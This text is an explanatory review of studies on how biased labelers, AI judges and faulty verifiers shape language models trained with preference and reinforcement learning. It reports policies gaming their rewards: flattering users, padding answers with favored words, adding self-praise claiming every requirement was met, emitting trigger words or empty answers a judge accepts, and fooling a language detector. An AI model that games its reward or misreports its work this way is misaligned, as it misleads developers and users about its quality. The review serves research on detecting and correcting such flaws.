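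Rare responses with very high rewards can also reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. Agreeing responses have a much higher mean reward. Starting from 50%, their share rises to 70% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, however, the policy almost never agrees, because e^(r/β) gives the few high-reward corrections more weight than all other responses combined. In the same way, a policy can learn to flatter, against the developer's wishes, if the reward model usually favors correction but gives a few flattering responses very high scores.

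The effect also depends on how often the reference policy shows the feature. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half of the responses have the feature and about 0.01 when 1% or 99% do. A model that almost always corrects a given mistake will therefore change little under weak optimization, even if the reward favors agreement. Strong optimization removes most of this protection. In the last row of the table for Labelers A and B, a feature that starts in 1% of responses reaches only 2.3% at β = 1 but 98% at β = 0.1.

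### Subtracting the bonus

If the extra reward is the problem, a developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues ask which policy stays closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does. The answer is the policy that results from subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing response, where

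penalty = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. For Labeler B's preference for length, the formula gives 0.85 at every β, which is exactly the false bonus. In general the penalty differs from prompt to prompt and changes with β. The paper also derives a single average penalty for all prompts, which would be more practical.

The result is a proof, and the remedy has not been tested. To apply the remedy, a developer would need a way to detect during training whether a response agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. If the detector had systematic errors of its own, the policy could exploit those too. The remedy also only stops sycophancy from growing beyond the reference policy's level, whereas labels without errors would have reduced it. For length, that level could even be the wrong target, because some prompts deserve longer answers than the reference policy gives.

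A penalty on one feature can also change others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. This is probably because hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model tends to give higher scores to the more confident answers that remain.

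## What happens when labels or judges are biased on purpose?

In ordinary preference data, nobody knows how large a bonus the labeler gives to length or tone, so the formulas above are hard to test. Researchers can instead insert a bias themselves, by adding slanted pairs to a dataset or a bonus to a judge's score, and then measure how strongly the reward model and the policy favor the chosen feature. In these experiments, slanting fewer than 1% of the labels was enough to make a reward model strongly favor a feature.

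### A few hundred pairs about formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained reward models to prefer bold text and lists. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained either format, so the remaining labels carried no direct information about them. They then created biased pairs by taking responses with bold text or a list, making a copy of each without the formatting, and labeling the formatted version as better. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model for one pass over the remaining UltraFeedback pairs and the biased pairs combined.

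The test used 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, and the two versions in each pair again differed only in that formatting. A reward model that ignored formatting would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

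If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, 0.7% is about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, a result near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so chance could explain some of the smaller steps in the table, but not the rise to 88% for bold text. The 57.5% in the first row may mean little, since a similar deletion elsewhere in the paper gave 49.0%.

So few pairs are probably enough because nothing in the rest of the data contradicts them. In a reward model that adds up weighted features, only pairs that differ in bold text affect the weight on bold text. Zhang and colleagues had deleted all the natural examples, so the 500 inserted pairs, all labeled the same way, were the only evidence about bold text. Even if every inserted label were wrong, the error rate of the whole dataset would be 0.7%. Random flips at that rate would weaken the signal by 1.4%, which a developer could offset with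 3% more labels.

Labels that nobody biased on purpose can have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues left the data unchanged, the reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Yet the imbalance in UltraFeedback's labels looks mild. In a standard version of the dataset, 34.5% of the preferred responses contain a list, compared with 27.9% of the others.

Deleting all the formatted pairs removed the preference but also 57% of the data, and it lowered the reward model's scores by 4 to 8 points in every category of the RewardBench benchmark. A reward model with separate outputs for quality and formatting, trained with a penalty on any correlation between the quality output and the amount of formatting, did better. It brought both preferences within 3 points of 50%, with little or no loss on RewardBench. But 50% may be the wrong target, because readers may find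 a list easier to use.

### Where reward models and people disagree

To find out which preferences people share, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. These features tend to occur together in ordinary responses, so a simple correlation can't separate their effects. The researchers therefore built counterfactual pairs, which differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, and these two rewrites formed the pair. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would have mixed the effect of the feature with side effects of rewriting, such as smoother wording.

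Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature. The researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but on only about 15% for structure, because people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did. A preference for lists is therefore not always an error, and a reward model without it may be less accurate. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

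The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, but they chose the sycophantic version less often overall than people did, so their errors were not biased toward flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, and when only one was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. The reward models may have learned their preferences from these imbalances, but the sample alone does not prove it, because the winning responses may also have been better in other ways.

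To reduce the biases, the researchers introduced opposite ones into the training data. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. That label is still right if it was right before and the addition did not improve the response. But the feature now appears only in the rejected response, so a reward model can learn to penalize it even if every label in the dataset is right.

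After further training on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary ones, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored those last two features more than people did before this training, so the new pairs pushed them too far against the features. Average scores on RewardBench barely changed, so a developer who tracked only that benchmark would have missed both the improvements and the damage.

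The study covers single English questions and doesn't examine policies trained with the reward model. A preference that shows up in pairs designed to isolate it may have less influence on a policy, because the policy's responses differ in many ways at once.

### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues did test whether the biases they inserted carried over to policies. They began with best-of-N sampling from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model that already formatted many of its responses. When the reward model biased toward both bold text and lists selected the responses, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The increases were modest, probably because the candidates also differed in content.

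In the next experiment, each reward model acted as an AI labeler for DPO. The Llama 3 model wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a preference pair. All the resulting policies, including the one trained with the baseline reward model, used more bold text and lists than the original model, so not all of the increase came from the inserted pairs. The inserted pairs affected which formatting increased most. A reward model biased toward bold text led to more bold text than the baseline did, and one biased toward both features led to more of both.

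### Offline and online training

DPO in this form is offline. The starting policy generates all the responses, the reward model labels them once, and the dataset stays fixed. A labeler's bias can affect such a dataset only through features that differ between the two responses in a pair. For example, a bias toward emojis affects no labels if no response contains one. In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses and the labeler keeps judging them. Once a favored feature becomes more common, later batches provide more chances to reinforce it.

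A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. To compare offline and online training, Zhang and colleagues switched to a Llama 3 model without preference training, which used bold text in only 0.37% of its responses. If the bold text is spread evenly over prompts, 1.8% of five-response sets include at least one response with bold text. That gives training a chance to reward bold text on about 1,100 of 60,000 prompts. After a first round of training raises the rate of bold text to around 4%, 19% of sets include it, or about 3,900 of the next 20,000 prompts. The second round would then have more than three times as many opportunities to reward bold text, even with a third as many prompts.

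The researchers gave each method the same 60,000 prompts. Offline DPO used them all at once. Iterative DPO, an online method, used them in three rounds of 20,000, with new responses from the latest policy in each round. The researchers also trained a policy with PPO, which is online throughout. The reward model was trained on a dataset with 0.7% biased pairs for bold text and 1.4% for lists.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K math score |
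|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

After one round, iterative DPO had produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with three times as many pairs. More labels on the starting policy's responses therefore seem to add little formatting compared with labels on new responses. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues also include online runs with one reward model trained on only 0.35% biased pairs for bold text and another trained on 0.7% for lists. They report that online training amplified the formatting in these runs too.

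However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of new responses. After each round of iterative DPO, the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy, so the KL penalty no longer held the model close to its starting point. If the reward stays the same, three full rounds multiply a response's probability by e^(r/β) three times, which has the same effect as one round at a third of the KL weight. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by 11.8. Multiplying the odds by that amount three times would have raised bold text to about 86% of responses and, by the same reasoning, lists to about 80%. Iterative DPO stayed well below both figures, so the moving reference policy could account for the entire difference from offline DPO. The comparison with PPO has a similar problem, because PPO's KL weight began at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

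The online comparison also lacks a run with the baseline reward model, so it doesn't show how much formatting would have appeared without the inserted pairs. Other developers had trained two public models from the same starting model, one with iterative DPO and one with PPO, using reward models with no inserted bias. The iterative DPO model used bold text in 41.5% of its responses, more than any policy in the table, and the PPO model used it in 7.9%. Lists appeared in 48.7% and 57.4% of their responses, respectively. These figures suggest that ordinary preference data can produce this much formatting by itself.

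The win rates also don't show whether the extra formatting was harmful. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with those of a reference model, and it adjusts for length but not for formatting. In the paper's own test, GPT-4 preferred the bold version of identical text 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 12 points on this benchmark but by only 1 point on GSM8K, which has checkable answers, so some of the 12 points may come from GPT-4's preference for bold text.

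### A judge with a hidden bonus

Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by recording quality and bias separately. In their test environment, CHERRL, the policy trains on the score

rubric score + 0.5 · (1 if the answer has the favored feature, otherwise 0)

One copy of Qwen3.5-27B gives each answer a rubric score from 0 to 1 by checking it against written criteria, and another copy detects the feature. The bonus is so large that an answer with the feature and a rubric score of 0.5 ties with a perfect answer that lacks the feature.

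The policy was Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The researchers trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an online method in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They used two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of medical questions. On both, they separately tested a bonus for each of their four features (words, friendly tone, self-praise and format).

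They dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the bonus had caused a clear gap between the training score and the rubric score, and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Any threshold for "clear" and "common" is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The benchmarks in the table match the training task. VerInstruct is paired with IFBench, another test of instruction following, and the medical questions are paired with HealthBench itself.

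| Training prompts and bonus | Exploitation begins | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, no bonus | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct, words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, no bonus | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench, tone | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |

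In the VerInstruct run with a bonus for words, the policy filled its answers with forms of "empower". The self-praising policies added notes declaring that the answer met every requirement. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three VerInstruct policies that exploited a bonus finished below their starting score, as did the self-praising HealthBench policy. The other two HealthBench policies improved, but much less than they would have without a bonus.

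Self-praise did the most damage in both cases, even though the policy took longest to exploit it. This agrees with the theory, in which a bias lowers quality most directly when the favored feature is more common in bad answers. Early in training, self-praise was the feature most strongly associated with failure at the task. But the favored words on VerInstruct were slightly more common in successful answers, and the bonus for them still lowered the score by 6 points. An association found in ordinary answers may not hold once a policy repeats a word far more often than those answers do.

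Someone relying on a general benchmark could have missed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge also favors some of the learned habits.

In real training, a developer sees only the combined score, so Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent that didn't know about the bonus could tell from the training logs when exploitation began. Their best agent compared answers from many different steps. Its estimate fell within the range of plausible starting points in four of the six runs and missed by at most 6 steps in the other two. A simpler monitor, which examined samples from 16 steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless,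 and the problem is visible only when nearly all answers start ending that way.

### Which biases a policy finds first

The starting points in the table range from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how often each feature already accompanied successful answers. For the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

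On VerInstruct, the ratios were 1.09 for words, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise. On HealthBench, they were 1.02 for tone, 0.91 for words and 0.57 for self-praise. Within each set of prompts, a higher ratio always went with an earlier start, a pattern that would occur by chance once in 36 times. The proposed reason is that a feature found in good answers spreads along with them, even before the policy has learned much from the bonus.

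In the covariance rule from the previous section, the initial push toward a feature is proportional to p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the feature's frequency. Here the gap is D + 0.5, where 0.5 is the bonus and D is the average rubric score of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it. The odds ratio leaves out p, but raising p from 1% to 20% makes the push 16 times as strong, while raising D from −0.2 to 0.2 makes it only 2.3 times as strong. Frequency could therefore matter more than association with good answers. It might also explain why the policy didn't exploit the bonus in two settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced those features and would have needed more training to discover the bonus.

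A later study, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), supports the role of frequency. It examined AI judges with several existing flaws, and multiplied how often the policy produced each flawed answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. The flaw with the highest product was usually the one the policy exploited first. Neither rate alone predicted this as well.

The CHERRL results for other bonus sizes also weaken the explanation based on odds ratios. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that exploitation still started later when the ratio was lower, but their figures show the opposite. With a bonus of 0.3, exploitation of format on VerInstruct began at step 316 with a ratio of 0.88, while exploitation of words on HealthBench began at step 133 with a ratio of 0.79. The order was also reversed with a bonus of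 1.0. These comparisons are between different sets of prompts, so they don't overturn the pattern within each set, but they suggest that the odds ratio is only one of several influences on when exploitation starts.

### How fast a bias spreads

Once exploitation began, five of the six policies adopted the feature quickly, and its share rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. With the usual bonus of 0.5, the share of top-scoring HealthBench answers with the favored words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The exception was the VerInstruct format, which required answers in three distinct parts and took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

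The researchers attribute this to Qwen3-4B's difficulty producing the format. When they asked the model directly for each feature, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for the words, 98.7% for the tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the format. An answer that lacks the format gets no bonus, so training has fewer successes to reinforce.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one slow run and does not easily account for the size of the slowdown. Measured in log-odds, the words spread about 25 times as fast as the format, even though the model succeeds two times in three. The different prompts may have contributed, since many instructions in VerInstruct already specify how an answer should look.

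The size of the bonus also made surprisingly little difference to how quickly the format spread. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format reached 30% of top-scoring answers at steps 311, 311 and 312. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty, rather than the size of the reward, determines the speed of learning. But something other than the bonus, such as the rubric score itself, may have made three-part answers more common. Knowing how often the format appears in training without a bonus would help to decide between these explanations. For the words on HealthBench, however, a larger bonus brought the 20% mark forward from step 139 to step 80.

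### Mixed biases and invisible ones

All these experiments insert a simple bias of known size. The inserted pairs in the formatting study differ only in formatting, and the bonus in CHERRL is the same for every prompt. An AI labeler's natural biases are often smaller, vary with the prompt, and occur together. Its preference for long responses may partly be a preference for lists, and both preferences may be partly justified. An experiment with one inserted bias can show that a policy can exploit it, but not how much of a real policy's wordiness comes from the labels, or which of several biases caused it.

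Inserting one bias doesn't remove others, and the rubric judge in CHERRL is an AI model that may have biases of its own. When two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is small compared with a bonus of 0.5, but a natural bias of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. The experiments also used only one small policy model, so they provide little evidence about how larger models would respond to the same bonuses.

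Mixed biases are also harder to correct than single ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study of two methods for weakening the link between reward and length. Both did so, but they also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response. The retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues had a similar side effect on lists. When a feature is sometimes good and sometimes bad, a correction has to distinguish the two cases, and experiments that insert an always undeserved bonus don't test this.

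Counting bold text or self-praise can also miss biases that leave no visible mark. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 to continue lists of numbers. A second copy scored the probability of each result, once with an instruction to love a certain animal and once without. For each prompt, the list whose probability rose most with the instruction became the chosen response, and the list whose probability rose least became the rejected one. After DPO on these pairs, the first model favored the judge's animal more than a control model did in multiple-choice questions. Swapping the chosen and rejected lists had the opposite effect. In some cases, a second round of training strengthened the preference.

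This design makes the effect as easy as possible to detect, because every label depends only on the difference between the two instructions, not on quality. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a more realistic procedure, GRPO with the judge's entire score as the reward. The hidden preference accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judge's total effect. The study tested 48 combinations of models, animals and types of text, and excluded two because the texts failed a validity check. The preference clearly passed to the policy in 17 of the remaining 46, and an eighteenth was borderline.

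The shifts were small. The relative likelihood of two animal names typically differed by about 7% between policies trained under opposite judges, and the shift often didn't affect the policies' answers. Transfer seems to depend on how closely the judge and policy are related. In the 48 combinations, the judge was a copy of the policy's base model. When Kim and Choi used a judge from a different model family, they detected no transfer, although the judge's scores still reflected its preference.

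## Is a systematic error worse than a random one at the same error rate?

A systematic error is often worse than a random one at the same error rate, but not always, and theory gives no general ranking. In the earlier calculation, ordinary DPO learned slightly more about quality from Labeler B, whose errors favor length, than from Labeler A, whose errors are random. The harm from B's labels comes from the preference for length they also teach, and its size depends on how harmful extra length is. That harm can be large. In *Learning Where It Matters*, flips that depended on length did far more damage than the same share of random flips.

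Few studies compare systematic and random errors at the same rate on preference pairs. Most experiments with both kinds of error instead use a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer as right or wrong. A verifier can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one.

### Arithmetic with a faulty verifier

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check such sums perfectly, so the researchers knew the true accuracy and could add exactly the errors they wanted. They trained with a variant of GRPO, using groups of four answers to each question.

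The random errors affected either wrong answers or correct ones, at a rate of 20% or 50%. The systematic errors followed simple rules. One rule accepted any answer that contained a given word, and another accepted any number close enough to the correct one. Two further rules rejected correct answers that contained, or lacked, a LaTeX marker that opens a formula. After 500 training steps, the researchers tested the models on 500 new questions:

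| Verifier's error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
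| Accepts numbers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%. The random errors and the wrongful rejections mostly slowed learning. The rules that accepted wrong answers either stalled training well below the clean result or, with "python", destroyed the model's initial ability. Egashira and colleagues saw the same patterns in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

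A random error can be worse than a systematic one, as it was for OLMo. When the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run, a larger loss than either formula rule caused. The researchers describe the effect of the random errors as a delay, but a 500-step run doesn't show whether OLMo would eventually have caught up.

Training stalled under the tolerance rule because the model learned to produce near misses, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. When all four answers to a question receive the same reward, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that question. Under a random error, the verifier accepts the same share of wrong answers however the policy changes. A random and a systematic error can therefore start training at the same rate and then diverge, because the policy can raise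 the rate of the systematic error by producing more of whatever triggers it.

Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage, because a systematic error can greatly change how a model writes while having little effect on its arithmetic. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. Both models eventually learned to do the sums, though later than usual. Qwen did so by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by adding repetitive English words that misled the language detector.

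### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

A policy rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" put it at the start of its answer and then worked through the sum as before. A policy rewarded for the other trigger word, "python", wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output.

To measure such differences, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's **conditional advantage** as the mean true advantage of all answers that contain the trigger. An answer's true advantage is its correct reward (1 or 0) minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The conditional advantage is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same questions, and negative if less often. It resembles the odds ratio that Wang and colleagues calculated for the hidden bonuses in CHERRL.

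The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
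| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"To the result" appears in ordinary explanations of a sum ("add 740.756 to the result"), so the policy could use it everywhere and still calculate correctly. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers, but it was so rare that it faded before training could reinforce it. "Add the first" was just as rare, but it spread along with the correct answers that contained it.

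These comparisons are the clearest evidence that the error rate alone doesn't determine the outcome. A verifier that accepts any answer containing "reason step by" mismarks at most 12.8% of the initial answers. One that accepts a random 20% of wrong answers initially mismarks about 17% of all answers, because OLMo starts by getting 84% of the questions wrong. Yet the model trained with the random errors reached 89.7% accuracy, while the model trained with the "reason step by" errors fell to 2%. The models trained with verifiers that accept "to the result" and "reason step by" also finished 66 points apart, although the two phrases were almost equally frequent at the start.

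*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, summarizes this result by saying that accuracy drops in line with conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The four phrases don't fit that summary. "Let me verify" has a negative product and did the least harm, while "to the result" has the highest product and lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Frequency affects whether a trigger spreads, and conditional advantage affects what happens to accuracy if it does.

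*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with a reward that ignored correctness. A Qwen2.5-7B model received 0.025 points for each of 40 reasoning phrases, such as "we know that", up to a total of 1. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.2%, not far below the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Accuracy then fell because the policy kept revisiting its earlier steps until it ran out of space for an answer. The favored words in CHERRL did similar harm once the policy overused them.

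### Triggers that work only some of the time

Egashira's word rules apply every time, whereas an AI labeler's preference for a feature usually only makes a given label more or less likely. In another test, the "python" rule accepted a wrong answer only some of the time. When the rate was 80%, Qwen's accuracy collapsed, began to recover after about 100 steps, and finished below the clean run. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

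A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that answers with the trigger are never correct and that the verifier accepts them with probability q. They earn q on average, while ordinary answers earn their accuracy, c. The trigger pays only as long as q is greater than c. If q is 1, it always pays. If q is 0.5, it stops paying once ordinary answers are right more than half the time, and a rare trigger may not spread far before then. (Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a conditional advantage that is too low. But that quantity depends on the true rewards, so it is the same whether the trigger works always or half the time.)

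The "Certainly" error needs a different explanation, because answers containing the word can be correct. Once every answer contains it, a verifier that always accepts the word can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the word gets a wrong answer accepted only half the time, the verifier then behaves exactly like one that accepts a random 50% of wrong answers, and correct answers still earn more reward on average. The systematic error has become a random one, although the policy still says "Certainly". In the experiment, final accuracy improved as the word became less likely to get wrong answers accepted.

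The direction of an error can matter more than its rate. Egashira and colleagues changed the tolerance rule so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, instead of both. This removed about half of the initial errors, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided rule pushes the policy toward answers that are too high, or too low, because it no longer rewards overestimates and underestimates equally.

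### Random errors are not all alike

In theory, random errors slow learning by a predictable factor. If a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, the expected reward of an answer is

a + (1 − a − b) · (1 if correct, 0 if wrong)

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the first term and leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. If both error rates equal e, then J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random flips shrink the signal in preference labels. According to *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, such noise only slows the policy's improvement if J is positive, but the policy drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

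Lv and colleagues ran the best-known test of this tolerance. They flipped the rewards for a random share of math questions, reversing all four answers to each affected question. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30%. J was still 0.4 at that point, and in theory learning should only have slowed. The model had also done poorly with correct rewards, so its training may already have been fragile.

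The Qwen result may also be too favorable because the model may have already seen the benchmark, in which case it might need little guidance to improve on it. In a test described by Gupta and Joshi, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B read the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reproduced the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random ones produced small and unstable gains at most, and reversed ones quickly ruined performance. Memorization probably doesn't fully explain the 40% result, since training failed at 50%. Models trained on Egashira's sums, which were also newly generated, tolerated a lot of random error too.

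How flips are distributed also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short Python problems with three tests each, where the reward is the share of tests passed. They reversed 10% of the test results in four different ways and then measured the final reward on 90 other problems with correct tests:

| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
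|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result for every answer to a problem | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every answer to a problem | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every result for a single answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

All four have the same error rate and the same effect on an answer's expected reward, but flips that affected single answers did more harm than flips that affected all the answers to a problem. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

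One possible explanation is that GRPO compares answers within groups. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and all are correct. Reversing all eight labels leaves the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the problem, just as it would with the correct labels. If only one label is reversed, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4, so the policy moves away from a correct answer. These steps cancel out on average but add noise, and they become more common as the policy improves and more of its groups are entirely correct.

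Lv and colleagues expected the opposite. They flipped whole questions because they thought flipping single answers would merely make rewards sparser and slow training. They trained with PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group in this way, so each view could be right for its own setup.

### When random errors lower the final result

Enough training should make up for random errors if they only slow learning, but Gupta and Joshi identify several conditions under which it doesn't. One is a fixed training budget, which may not allow for the extra steps. If the speed of learning is proportional to J, flipping 40% of rewards makes the same progress take five times as many steps.

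Another is a KL penalty, which sets a limit that longer training can't remove. With KL weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). If a model starts at 20% accuracy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy is more than 99.9% accurate with correct rewards. With 40% of rewards flipped, J is 0.2 and the optimal policy is only 65% accurate. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the numbers. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always answers correctly as long as J is positive. Lv and colleagues used no KL penalty, which may partly explain why their model tolerated so many flips.

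El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou used a penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, but left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the probability of an answer. Random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the setup caused some of the loss.

Even J doesn't fully predict how much harm a verifier's errors do. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues with J fixed at 0.3, a verifier that mostly rejected correct programs led to a score of 16.0, and one that mostly accepted wrong programs led to 14.6, compared with 20.8 with correct tests. In OLMo's results on arithmetic, rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones. With J at 0.5 in both cases, OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of the correct answers and 6.1 when it accepted half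 of the wrong ones.

### Errors of real judges

The errors discussed so far were all artificial, but Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's reward on the true tests peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it was trained with correct tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This suggests that the policy was exploiting the smaller judge's mistakes. However, they did only one run per judge, and the two judges differed both in how often they erred and in which programs they misjudged.

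Other natural judges have failed in the same way as the artificial triggers. In one case that Gupta and Joshi collected, an AI judge tended to accept answers with a generic opening, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned that the judge accepted empty answers.

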